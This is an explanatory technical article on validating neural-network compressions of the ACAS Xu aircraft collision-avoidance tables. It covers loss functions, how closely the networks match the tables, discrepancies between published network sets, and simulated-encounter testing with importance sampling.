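# Validating neural-network versions of aircraft collision-avoidance logic against safety requirements

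## What does the neural network replace, and what counts as a requirement?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and advises the pilot how to manoeuvre when a collision threatens. It is a last resort for when airspace design, flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the crew find the other aircraft by eye and prepares them for a possible manoeuvre. A resolution advisory recommends a manoeuvre, for instance a range of vertical rates to fly. Research on the decision logic mostly concerns resolution advisories, and usually calls them just "advisories". Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

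Airliners have carried a rule-based collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, since the 1990s. Its intended successors, the ACAS X family, choose advisories using tables of numbers that engineers compute in advance. Some of these tables are too large for the computers on board, so researchers have compressed them into small neural networks. Each network approximates a table, which itself depends on the designers' choice of penalties and their assumptions about how aircraft move. A safety argument for the network therefore has to cover both how closely it matches the table and whether those choices and assumptions are sound.

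### From rules to tables

Two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require collision avoidance equipment on large aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains the resulting TCAS logic. The system projects the paths of both aircraft at constant velocity and issues an alert if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. To choose a manoeuvre, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. It then projects each advisory in that direction and picks the weakest one that achieves a required separation. In the review's example, the required separation is 400 ft, and the advisories range from limiting the climb to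 500 ft per minute to descending at 2,500 ft per minute.

Many other rules deal with uncertain tracks and with strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory. Katz and colleagues cite a modelling estimate that TCAS on one of the two aircraft cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight. But TCAS produces many nuisance alerts in dense airspace, and it is difficult to change because a small edit to one rule can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

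The designers of ACAS X instead specified how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and had a computer derive the advisories. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, selects from the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, and a companion mode, Xo, covers special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft, sXu small unmanned aircraft, and Xr helicopters. These three use gentler vertical advisories and add turns to compensate.

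Regulators have gone furthest with ACAS Xa. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added it to the international standards from 3 November 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, and exempts unmanned aircraft from having to carry one. According to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a presentation for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), US operating rules also allow either system, but no manufacturer had by then obtained or sought certification under the FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa.

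The other variants are less far along. ACAS Xu and sXu have published standards, but EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that Xa and Xo were the only ACAS X variants allowed in European airspace. In the United States, AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reported in April 2026 that an unmanned system built around ACAS X had undergone trials to support certification. The standard for the helicopter variant, ACAS Xr, was late. In *Minutes SC147 WG75 Meeting108* (2025), the US standards body RTCA set June 2026 as its target for the final text, but its *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) still listed that text without a document number.

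### How dynamic programming fills the table

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under chance. A state *s* describes the encounter at one moment, and an action *a* is an advisory. The transition probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that the encounter moves from state *s* to state *s′* in one time step after advisory *a*. "Markov" means this chance depends only on the present state and action. A cost *C*(*s*, *a*) penalises undesirable events. The heaviest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, the simulated failure event in which two aircraft come closer than fixed horizontal and vertical limits (500 ft horizontally in the ACAS Xu studies). Advisories carry smaller costs because they disturb the flight.

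Dynamic programming solves such a model backwards from the end. With *k* decisions left, the score of an advisory is its immediate cost, taken as negative, plus the average of the best scores available in the states that may follow:

$$Q_k(s,a) = -C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation. At the last decision, the value of the final outcome replaces the maximum on the right. The highest score is best here, but some papers store costs instead, which makes the lowest score best.

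A toy encounter with invented numbers shows the procedure. Two decisions remain before the aircraft pass, and the intruder is either on a collision course or clear. At each decision, the system can advise a turn or issue no advisory. A near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 100, and each turn advisory carries a penalty of 6. An intruder on a collision course stays on it through the next step with probability 0.5 without an advisory and 0.1 with a turn. A clear intruder moves onto a collision course with probability 0.02 without an advisory and 0.01 with a turn.

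| Decisions left | State | Score of no advisory | Score of a turn | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision course | −0.5 × 100 = −50 | −6 − 0.1 × 100 = −16 | Turn |
| 1 | Clear | −0.02 × 100 = −2 | −6 − 0.01 × 100 = −7 | No advisory |
| 2 | Collision course | 0.5 × (−16) + 0.5 × (−2) = −9 | −6 + 0.1 × (−16) + 0.9 × (−2) = −9.4 | No advisory |

With two decisions left, the best choice on a collision course is to wait. Waiting ends in a near mid-air collision 6% of the time, against 2.8% for turning at once, but it scores better because it leads to 0.5 turn advisories on average instead of 1.1. If the designer lowers the penalty for a turn advisory from 6 to 5, waiting scores −8.5 and turning at once scores −8.3, so the best choice switches to an immediate turn even though the aircraft and their movements are the same. A table can therefore be mathematically optimal and still accept more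 collision risk than its users would want, if the designer set the penalty for an alert too high.

### Inputs, outputs and uncertainty in ACAS Xu

The neural-network research has concentrated on the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. Its score table, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe it in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, has seven state variables:

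- the distance from ownship to intruder (ρ);
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (θ);
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading (ψ);
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ);
- the previous advisory.

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The time τ accounts for the vertical dimension, and the previous advisory lets the logic keep its advice consistent over time. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no avoiding manoeuvre), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The table holds a score for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points. Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one.

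Sensors also leave some doubt about which state the aircraft are in. ACAS Xu represents that doubt as a set of possible states *s*⁽ⁱ⁾ with weights *b*(*s*⁽ⁱ⁾), and it chooses the advisory with the best weighted score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

Suppose the toy encounter has one decision left and the tracker gives a 20% chance that the intruder is on a collision course. No advisory then scores 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−2) = −11.6, and a turn scores 0.2 × (−16) + 0.8 × (−7) = −8.8. The turn scores higher, so the system advises it even though the intruder is probably clear. At a 10% chance, no advisory scores −6.8 and a turn scores −7.9, so the system issues no advisory.

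A list of the best advisory at every grid point could not replace the table, because the weighted sum uses the size of every score. The scores are also needed when several intruders are present, since the system can add up the scores for each intruder or go by the worst case among them. A replacement has to preserve the scores closely enough that the same advisory still has the best sum. In the toy table, a gap of 0.4 separates waiting from turning.

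### The memory problem

For the horizontal logic, dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrink it by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly. The reduced table has 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and still takes more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues call this the "original" table and train their networks to imitate it. Comparing a network with this table therefore cannot detect errors introduced by removing grid points.

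Two gigabytes is little for a modern computer, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, which makes it attractive to run the logic on older equipment. Julian and colleagues found no formal storage limit for such equipment but judged that a representation under 120 MB, roughly a seventeenth of 2 GB, would be small enough. Newer hardware has eased the constraint but not removed it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory, while embedding the reduced table requires at least 4 GiB.

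Julian and colleagues report that a simpler method, block compression, was adequate for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, whose vertical-only tables are much smaller. Block compression works because many states have identical scores. The memory argument for neural networks therefore applies mainly to the unmanned variants, which regulators have not yet accepted as widely.

Sources disagree on whether any certified aircraft system already uses a neural version. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a 2026 trade article, claims that onboard versions of ACAS X use deep neural networks for compression and have flown on commercial aircraft for years. He gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Maggard's statement that nobody had applied for an ACAS Xa certification by September 2023. Christensen and colleagues, who work on getting such networks certified, still treat them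 as research. They test their method on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa.

The standards would not obviously rule out a neural network. EUROCAE (2023), the European standards body, says the ACAS X algorithm document specifies the intended output but lets manufacturers choose the software and hardware. A manufacturer could in principle use a network and say little about it in public. But the available evidence does not confirm that any certified aircraft system uses a neural version, and Bianco's sentence gives too little detail to establish that one does.

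### The chain from need to behaviour

A collision-avoidance system should keep aircraft from colliding without giving crews so many false alarms that they stop trusting it. Developers turn that need into written requirements, costs and assumptions about how aircraft move. Dynamic programming uses the costs and assumptions to produce a score table, which engineers thin out and use to train a network. The network then runs inside an aircraft, where a tracker estimates the state and the software may adjust the scores (an "online cost") before choosing an advisory. A pilot or autopilot responds after some delay.

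SAE ARP4754B, the aviation industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B, defines *validation* as establishing that the requirements are correct and complete, and *verification* as establishing that an implementation meets them. A system can therefore pass verification even when a requirement is wrong or leaves out a hazard nobody thought of.

| Link | What can go wrong | Kind of check |
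|---|---|---|
| Need to requirements, costs and assumptions | A hazard is missing, an alert costs too much, the model of aircraft movement is unrealistic | Validation of requirements |
| Costs and assumptions to full table | The computation contains an error or the grid is too coarse | Verification of the table |
| Full table to reduced table | Thinning removes states where the best advisory changes | Verification of the reduced table |
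| Reduced table to network | The network's best advisory differs from the table's | Verification of the network |
| Network to aircraft behaviour | Advisories that look sensible one at a time lead to a near mid-air collision | Verification, if a written safety target exists; it can also expose faulty requirements |

The lookup table is an implementation of the costs, and could be wrong, but it also serves as the requirement for the network. Christensen and colleagues explicitly treat it as the formal specification, so full agreement with it counts as complete verification. The published standard encourages this view. According to the extract on GlobalSpec, the ACAS Xu algorithm description does not discuss how the tables were optimised, and a manufacturer who follows it receives them ready-made.

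Researchers have also checked networks against written properties, such as a rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. These properties are requirements too, and someone has to establish that they are correct and sufficient. Even a rigorous proof that the network satisfies them is only verification, because it takes the properties as given.

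Simulated encounters can test either the requirements or how well a network copies its table, so calling both "validation" often causes confusion. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revision of ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. It evaluates the decision logic itself, regardless of who later implements it, so it can show whether an optimised table performs badly in European traffic. The results are therefore evidence about the requirements, provided the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. If an engineer runs the same encounters only to check whether a network performs as well as its table, they test how well the network copies the table. In the toy encounter, a network that reproduced every score exactly would pass this test, even though it would still wait when waiting carries a 6% collision risk.

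## How is the table compressed, and how closely do the networks match it?

A neural network replaces the table's stored scores with a formula that computes them on demand. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single network on the whole reduced table. Julian and colleagues later split the network into 45 smaller ones and fixed two problems in the training.

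### One network for the whole table

The 2016 network takes the seven state variables as inputs and returns five scores, one for each advisory. It has six hidden layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs) between the inputs and outputs. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and there are about 600,000 of them. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the space that the table's 600 million numbers need.

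Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the network 65,536 states from the table at a time, compares its scores with the stored ones, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Julian, Lopez and colleagues ran through the table 1,200 times, which took four days on four graphics processors.

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same states. Machine-learning engineers normally hold back some data to test a network on new cases, but here the full list of grid points is known and the aim is to memorise it. This is a reasonable way to judge a copy, though it does not test states between the grid points, where the table returns the scores of the nearest grid point and the network computes a smooth transition.

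The network's typical error was 0.923, and simpler methods did much worse for their size. Julian and colleagues fitted a linear formula, but its typical error was 17.9, about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB had typical errors above 3.0 and changed the best advisory in more than 6% of states. A method that uses the table's symmetries to shrink it could preserve the best advisory in 99.66% of states, but the result was still 813 MB.

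### Why squared error is the wrong target

Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how far the network's scores are from the table's. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two sets of scores. A network with a small error can still rank the wrong advisory first, because the two best scores are close together in many states.

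The toy encounter from the previous section has such a state. With two decisions left on a collision course, no advisory scores −9 and a turn scores −9.4. Suppose training could end in either of two networks:

| | Score of no advisory | Score of a turn | Best | Sum of squared errors | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | −9.0 | −9.4 | No advisory | | |
| Network A | −9.3 | −9.1 | Turn | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.90 |
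| Network B | −8.6 | −9.8 | No advisory | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

Network A has the lower squared error because both its scores are closer to the table's, yet it changes the advisory. Network B keeps the advisory because its larger errors widen the gap between the two scores.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error by a set factor when the network rates the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The factor is four times as large for the best advisory, because each state has one best advisory and four others. With the example's invented factors of 8 and 2, Network B has the lower loss.

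They trained the network to reproduce the scores rather than only name the best advisory, because the running system needs the scores themselves. In HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the software just picks the advisory with the best score, so Christensen and colleagues trained networks to name that advisory and found that this generally improved agreement.

### How often the best advisory changes

The researchers ran the trained network at every grid point and compared its best advisory with the table's. Where the table advised a turn, the network trained with the asymmetric loss gave the same advisory in 90–94% of states, depending on the turn, compared with 72–74% for plain squared error. Over all states, including those where the table advised "clear of conflict", Julian and colleagues report a policy error of 2.02%, so the best advisory differed in about 2.4 million of the 120 million states.

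The overall figure looks much better than the figures for turns because the advice across most of the grid is "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. If at least 6% of the turn states disagree, and all disagreements together make up 2.02% of the grid, then turn states make up at most about a third of the grid. An average over the grid therefore mostly measures how well the network reproduces the advice to do nothing. The average also weights every grid point equally, however often aircraft pass through it, so it doesn't measure the chance of a wrong advisory in flight.

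The policy error covers only the top advisory. Julian, Lopez and colleagues also checked the ranking below it:

| What changed | Share of states, neural network | Share of states, most faithful folded table |
|---|---|---|
| The best advisory | 2.07% | 0.34% |
| The order of the best two | 23.83% | 7.33% |
| The order of any advisories | 37.94% | 18.35% |

Some of these swaps are probably harmless exchanges between nearly equal scores, since even the very faithful folded table has so many. But the lower ranks also affect what the aircraft does. When the system adds up scores for several possible states or intruders, an advisory that is second best in each can have the best total. A network with a 2% policy error at single grid points could therefore disagree with the table more than 2% of the time after scores are added, which the published error rates do not measure.

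### From one network to 45

The single network was small but slow. One pass through it took about 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and in simulation the network took fifty times as long as the table. The system has one second to choose each advisory. In that time it may have to score several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders, then look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. Old avionics hardware could not run the hundreds of passes this may take within a second.

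Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retraining after each cut. By the time they had removed 60%, the score and policy errors had both doubled, and the speedup would still have been too small.

Splitting the single network into 45 separate ones worked better. The researchers trained one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and the table's nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs, and the system runs only the one that applies. With six hidden layers of 45 units, a network has about 11,000 parameters, so the whole set takes up no more memory than the single network did. The split version ran 3% faster than the table.

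The developers revised the table's scores at the same time, because the old scores had produced many split advisories, in which the system declares the encounter clear and then has to alert again. Julian and colleagues trained the 45 networks on the revised scores but do not report a policy error for these networks. The often-quoted 2.02% is therefore the policy error of the single network trained on the earlier scores.

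### A penalty with a sharp edge

In simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks led to more near mid-air collisions and more reversals of turn direction than the table did. Julian and colleagues looked for places where the networks matched the table poorly and found that one cause was how the designers had built the table.

The designers had added a penalty to stop the system from ending an alert too early. It lowers the score of clear of conflict when two conditions hold: the previous advisory was a turn, and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight on. The predicted time *t* and distance *d* of closest approach follow from the state variables:

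$$t = -\frac{\rho\,(\cos\theta\,\Delta v_x + \sin\theta\,\Delta v_y)}{\Delta v_x^2 + \Delta v_y^2}$$

$$d = \sqrt{(\rho\cos\theta + t\,\Delta v_x)^2 + (\rho\sin\theta + t\,\Delta v_y)^2}$$

Here Δ*v*ₓ = *v*_int cos ψ − *v*_own and Δ*v*ᵧ = *v*_int sin ψ are the intruder's speed relative to the ownship, along and across the ownship's heading.

When two aircraft fly towards each other on parallel tracks, the penalty applies if the tracks are 3,990 ft apart but not if they are 4,010 ft apart. In the case that Julian and colleagues plotted, the score for "clear of conflict" far from the intruder was −15 or lower where the penalty applied and close to zero elsewhere.

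Most costs in the table fade gradually from one state to the next, because dynamic programming passes them backwards through the encounter. This penalty does not spread, because once the system has advised clear of conflict, the previous advisory is no longer a turn and the penalty cannot apply at the next step.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump with a very steep slope. That takes up many of its units, and because every parameter influences many states, the fit also gets worse elsewhere. The fix was to subtract the penalty from the training data, train on the smoother scores, and use ordinary code to add the penalty back to the network's output. The new networks matched the table better even at close range, where the penalty had not been the obvious problem.

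After this repair, a network and a formula together replace the table. Anyone who analyses the network's raw output has to add the penalty first, or they will be studying advisories the aircraft would never receive.

Christensen and colleagues suspect that a different kind of jump causes trouble in HorizontalCAS. Bearings of −180° and 180° both mean directly behind, but they lie at opposite ends of the input range, and nothing in the network's structure makes its outputs for the two agree. They suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead, but leave this for later work.

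### Costs added after the lookup

With the penalty removed and added back, the networks' advisories matched the table's well, but the simulations still showed too many reversals. Julian and colleagues traced these to the online costs, which adjust the stored scores so that designers can tune the running system without computing a new table. After a strong turn advisory, one important online cost lowers the scores of the clear-of-conflict and weak-turn advisories so that the system does not end the strong turn too soon.

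The asymmetric loss had made the networks resistant to this tuning. It rewards errors that widen the gap between the best advisory and the rest, and a wider gap takes a larger adjustment to close. Suppose that an online cost in the toy encounter lowers the score of no advisory by 0.5:

| | Adjusted score of no advisory | Score of a turn | Best after the online cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | −9.5 | −9.4 | Turn |
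| Network A | −9.8 | −9.1 | Turn |
| Network B | −9.1 | −9.8 | No advisory |

The online cost changes the table's advisory but not Network B's, so Network B, which the asymmetric loss favoured, is now the network that gives the wrong advice.

Julian and colleagues kept the stored scores as the training target but changed which advisory the loss treats as best. They chose the advisory that scored best after the online costs were added to the table. In the toy encounter this is the turn, so Network A's loss falls to 0.18, Network B's rises to 8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.60, and training now favours Network A. On the real system, the retrained networks responded to online costs much more like the table, and their simulated results moved closer to the table's.

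In this state, Network A disagrees with the stored table but agrees with the running system, so a count of advisories that match the table would mark it as an error. The full specification of the horizontal logic also includes the online costs and the order in which the software applies them. An engineer who checks a network against the table alone could therefore reject a good network or accept a bad one. Julian and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also ran the complete system in simulated encounters.

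### A comparison with later tables

Most outside research uses another set of 45 networks, which is publicly available. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of neural networks, used a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks as its case study. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the public networks as having six layers of 50 units each. Julian and colleagues report 45 units per layer, and their parameter count confirms that this is not a misprint. A network with five inputs, six layers of 45 units and five outputs has 10,850 parameters, which fits their figure of about 11,000, whereas one with layers of 50 units has 13,305.

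Outsiders cannot easily check how closely the public networks match the table they were trained on, because they do not have that table. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the original training data as unavailable and corrects faults in the networks using the networks' own scores instead.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, did have access to a set of ACAS Xu tables. Their main subject is an exact way of compressing them, but they also tested five of the public networks, one for each previous advisory, and counted how often the network and the table gave the same advisory:

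| Network | States where the table advises clear of conflict | States where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The figures for turns are far below the 2016 network's 90–94%. Boniol and colleagues conclude that neural networks are systematically weak where correct advice matters most. That conclusion would follow if the networks had been trained on these tables, but the paper never says they were, and several details suggest they were not.

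Boniol and colleagues used five tables, one for each previous advisory, with about 449 million states in total. Each table covers 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed, which makes about 90 million states. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states in total and, like the public networks, nine values of τ. The newer tables take up 944 MB each, or 4.7 GB together, compared with a little over 2 GB for the older one.

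The dates do not match either. *Reluplex* was using a set of 45 networks by February 2017, whereas Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified and cite the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020. The developers revised the scores once while Julian and colleagues were working on the compression, and had several more years to revise them again before the standard appeared.

The public networks therefore almost certainly learned from an earlier table. Even if no score had changed between the two tables, a 120-million-state table would lack at least 73% of the states in the comparison. The 57–70% agreement reflects both the networks' errors in copying their own table and any changes the developers made afterwards, and the paper does not separate the two.

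Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they compared each network only at the value of τ it was built for. If they also used other values, their count makes the networks look worse than they are. The count also does not distinguish between advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one and advising "clear of conflict" instead of a turn, although the danger could be very different. If the public networks were trained with online costs, some of their disagreements with the stored scores would be deliberate.

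The five public networks that Boniol and colleagues tested would be poor substitutes for the newer tables, because they give a different advisory in 30–43% of the states where those tables call for a turn. A proof that a public network has some property is therefore weak evidence about the standardised system. To find out how much accuracy is lost through compression itself, someone would have to train networks of the same size on the newer tables and repeat the count.

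### Systems with similar names

Irfan, Julian and colleagues made a cleaner measurement for small unmanned aircraft in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of the ACAS sXu table and compared them with that same table. The networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu ones, at 792 kB for the whole set, and matched the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. Their policy error of 5.6% is nearly three times that of the 2016 network, for a table of almost the same size. The paper does not report turns separately. Its average again includes some very easy cases, because at the largest value of τ the table always advises clear of conflict, and a constant could replace the five networks for that value.

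Researchers can check HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS exhaustively because their tables are public. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft speeds, so each of its networks needs only three inputs and has to reproduce 53,792 states. The best networks that Christensen and colleagues tried had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units and matched at least 97% of the data. The VerticalCAS networks matched their data even more closely, although the tables are larger. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to each network having more training data and no angles among its inputs.

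The table below lists the systems that researchers have studied.

| System | Networks | Hidden layers | States in the table copied | Agreement on the best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 network | 1 | 6, about 600,000 parameters in total | 120 million | 98% overall, 90–94% on turns |
| Simulated array of Julian and colleagues | 45 | 6 of 45 units | Revised scores, size not given | Not reported |
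| Public ACAS Xu networks | 45 | 6 of 50 units | Table not available | Unknown for their own table; 57–70% on turns against newer tables |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | Varies by study | 2.2 million | At least 97% in the best designs |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | Varies by study | 36.5 million | At least 97% in the best designs |
| ACAS sXu prototype | 50 | 5 of 30 units | 121 million | 94.4% overall |

Papers often call several of these "the ACAS Xu networks". For example, Boniol and colleagues attribute the 50-unit networks to the paper by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, which describes 45-unit ones. The mix-up matters because the evidence is spread across the systems. Julian and colleagues ran their large encounter simulations with the 2016 network and the 45-unit array, while Bak and Tran searched for collisions using the public 50-unit networks. A good simulation result for the array therefore does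 not contradict a collision found with the 50-unit networks. Similarly, because the ownship's speed alone can range from 100 to 1,200 ft per second in ACAS Xu, a proof about HorizontalCAS at one pair of speeds does not cover it.

The name HorizontalCAS can refer to more than one version. Bak and Tran describe an analysis with an intruder speed of 185 ft per second and distances below 50,000 ft. The release that Christensen and colleagues used has an intruder speed of 200 ft per second and distances up to 56,000 ft.

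## How are the networks tested in simulated encounters?

Estimating how many aircraft would collide requires simulating whole encounters, because an encounter passes through dozens of states and each advisory changes the states that follow. The share of grid points where a network matches its table does not capture this. Julian, Lopez and colleagues ran the 2016 network and its table through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues later ran the 45-network versions through 10 million. These two tests are the main evidence that a compressed network performs as well as the table.

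### One encounter from start to finish

A simulation starts by drawing two trajectories from an encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft may fly near each other. The trajectories describe what both aircraft would do if neither had a collision-avoidance system. The program then moves the aircraft forward, and for ACAS Xu it repeats the following steps every second:

1. A sensor model adds errors to the true positions and speeds.
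2. The tracker converts these measurements into a weighted set of possible states.
3. The logic looks up or computes the scores, applies the online costs and picks the best advisory.
4. A response model determines how soon and how closely the pilot or autopilot follows the advisory.
5. A model of aircraft motion computes the new positions. The ownship manoeuvres, while the intruder keeps to the trajectory drawn for it.

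Both ACAS Xu tests included sensor noise. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which describes a method of searching for likely failures, uses a similar simulation loop but assumes noise-free sensors.

When the aircraft have passed each other, the program checks whether they came within the limits for a near mid-air collision, usually 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The program then flies the same two trajectories again without the system. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), a study of avoidance manoeuvres for small drones, sorts each pair of runs into one of four groups. The numbers here are invented:

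| | Collision with the system | No collision with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Collision without the system | 10 (not prevented) | 90 (prevented) |
| No collision without the system | 5 (caused) | 9,895 (no difference) |

The system reduces collisions from 100 to 15, but it causes five of those 15. The tests therefore also need encounters that would have ended harmlessly without the system. If the engineers simulated only the 100 encounters that would have ended in collision, they would count 10 collisions and miss the other five.

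### Where the trajectories come from

Most US encounter models come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one built from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. The researchers searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that had lost standard separation and were at risk of colliding, and removed deliberate cases such as formation flights and parallel runway approaches. That left 411,867 encounters, about 90% of them below 10,000 ft.

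Each encounter lasts 50 seconds, 40 before the moment of least horizontal distance and 10 after it. Sixteen variables describe it, including altitude, airspace class, speeds, turn rates, climb rates and miss distances. Kochenderfer and colleagues divided each variable into between two and twelve ranges, which gives about 450 billion possible combinations, too many to estimate how likely each one is from 400,000 encounters.

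A Bayesian network makes the problem manageable by drawing the variables one at a time and letting each depend on only a few others. For instance, the program first draws an altitude layer, then draws an airspace class using the frequencies that the radars recorded in that layer. Drawing every variable independently would be simpler but would produce aircraft that climb steeply while turning sharply, which real aircraft seldom do.

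A second Bayesian network updates the climb and turn rates every second. In the lowest altitude layer, the higher aircraft was within 400 ft per minute of level flight for about 7.7 million of the recorded seconds. One second later, it was still nearly level in 99.66% of cases, descending in 0.20% and climbing in 0.14%. Over 50 seconds, this gives an aircraft a 16% probability of leaving level flight, and it may do so just after the system has chosen an advisory. Finally, the program shifts and rotates the two tracks so that the aircraft pass at the sampled miss distance if neither takes avoiding action.

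Kochenderfer and colleagues checked their model by comparing 10,000 encounters it generated with the radar data, using features that the model does not include as variables. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.42% of generated encounters and 12.46% of real ones. They closed on each other very slowly in 0.56% of generated encounters and 0.34% of real ones. The generated encounters are close to the recorded traffic, but both differences are larger than chance would explain in a sample of that size. The radar data also include aircraft that were already responding to TCAS. The researchers could not identify those responses, so they left them in and expected little bias.

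This model is "correlated", meaning that it draws both trajectories together, because an air traffic controller has probably already intervened. Uncorrelated models draw them separately, to represent aircraft that come close without such coordination. The choice of model matters for unmanned aircraft because they may meet both kinds of traffic.

### Drawing dangerous encounters more often

Near mid-air collisions are rare even among close encounters. If the probability of one is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, simulating 10,000 ordinary encounters would produce one or two. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic and weight the results to correct for this.

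Suppose 1% of encounters in real traffic are close and 99% are distant, but an engineer simulates 5,000 of each. Close encounters are now fifty times too common, so each gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Each distant encounter gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 250 of the close encounters and one of the distant ones end in a near mid-air collision, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{250 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98}{10{,}000} = 6.98 \times 10^{-4}$$

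Simply dividing 251 collisions by 10,000 encounters would give 2.5%, which is 36 times too high.

Kochenderfer and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous miss distances. The program draws a horizontal miss distance *h* and a vertical miss distance *v* from densities *f* and *g* that the engineer chooses. It draws the other variables *y* from the encounter model as before. The estimate over *N* encounters is

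$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(h_i, v_i \mid y_i)}{f(h_i)\,g(v_i)}$$

where *p* is the density in the encounter model and *c* is 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0 otherwise. In their example, 95% of the horizontal miss distances are below 500 ft, and the vertical ones follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 ft. About 17% of encounters would then end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance, so far fewer runs go to waste.

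### What the tests count

The ACAS Xu tests report four probabilities per encounter:

| Measure | Event |
|---|---|
| P(NMAC) | The aircraft have a near mid-air collision |
| P(Alert) | The system issues an alert |
| P(Reversal) | The system changes the direction of its advisory |
| P(Split) | The system declares the encounter clear between two turn alerts |

The simulations use near mid-air collisions as a proxy for actual collisions. This lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point instead of modeling its wings and tail. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision.

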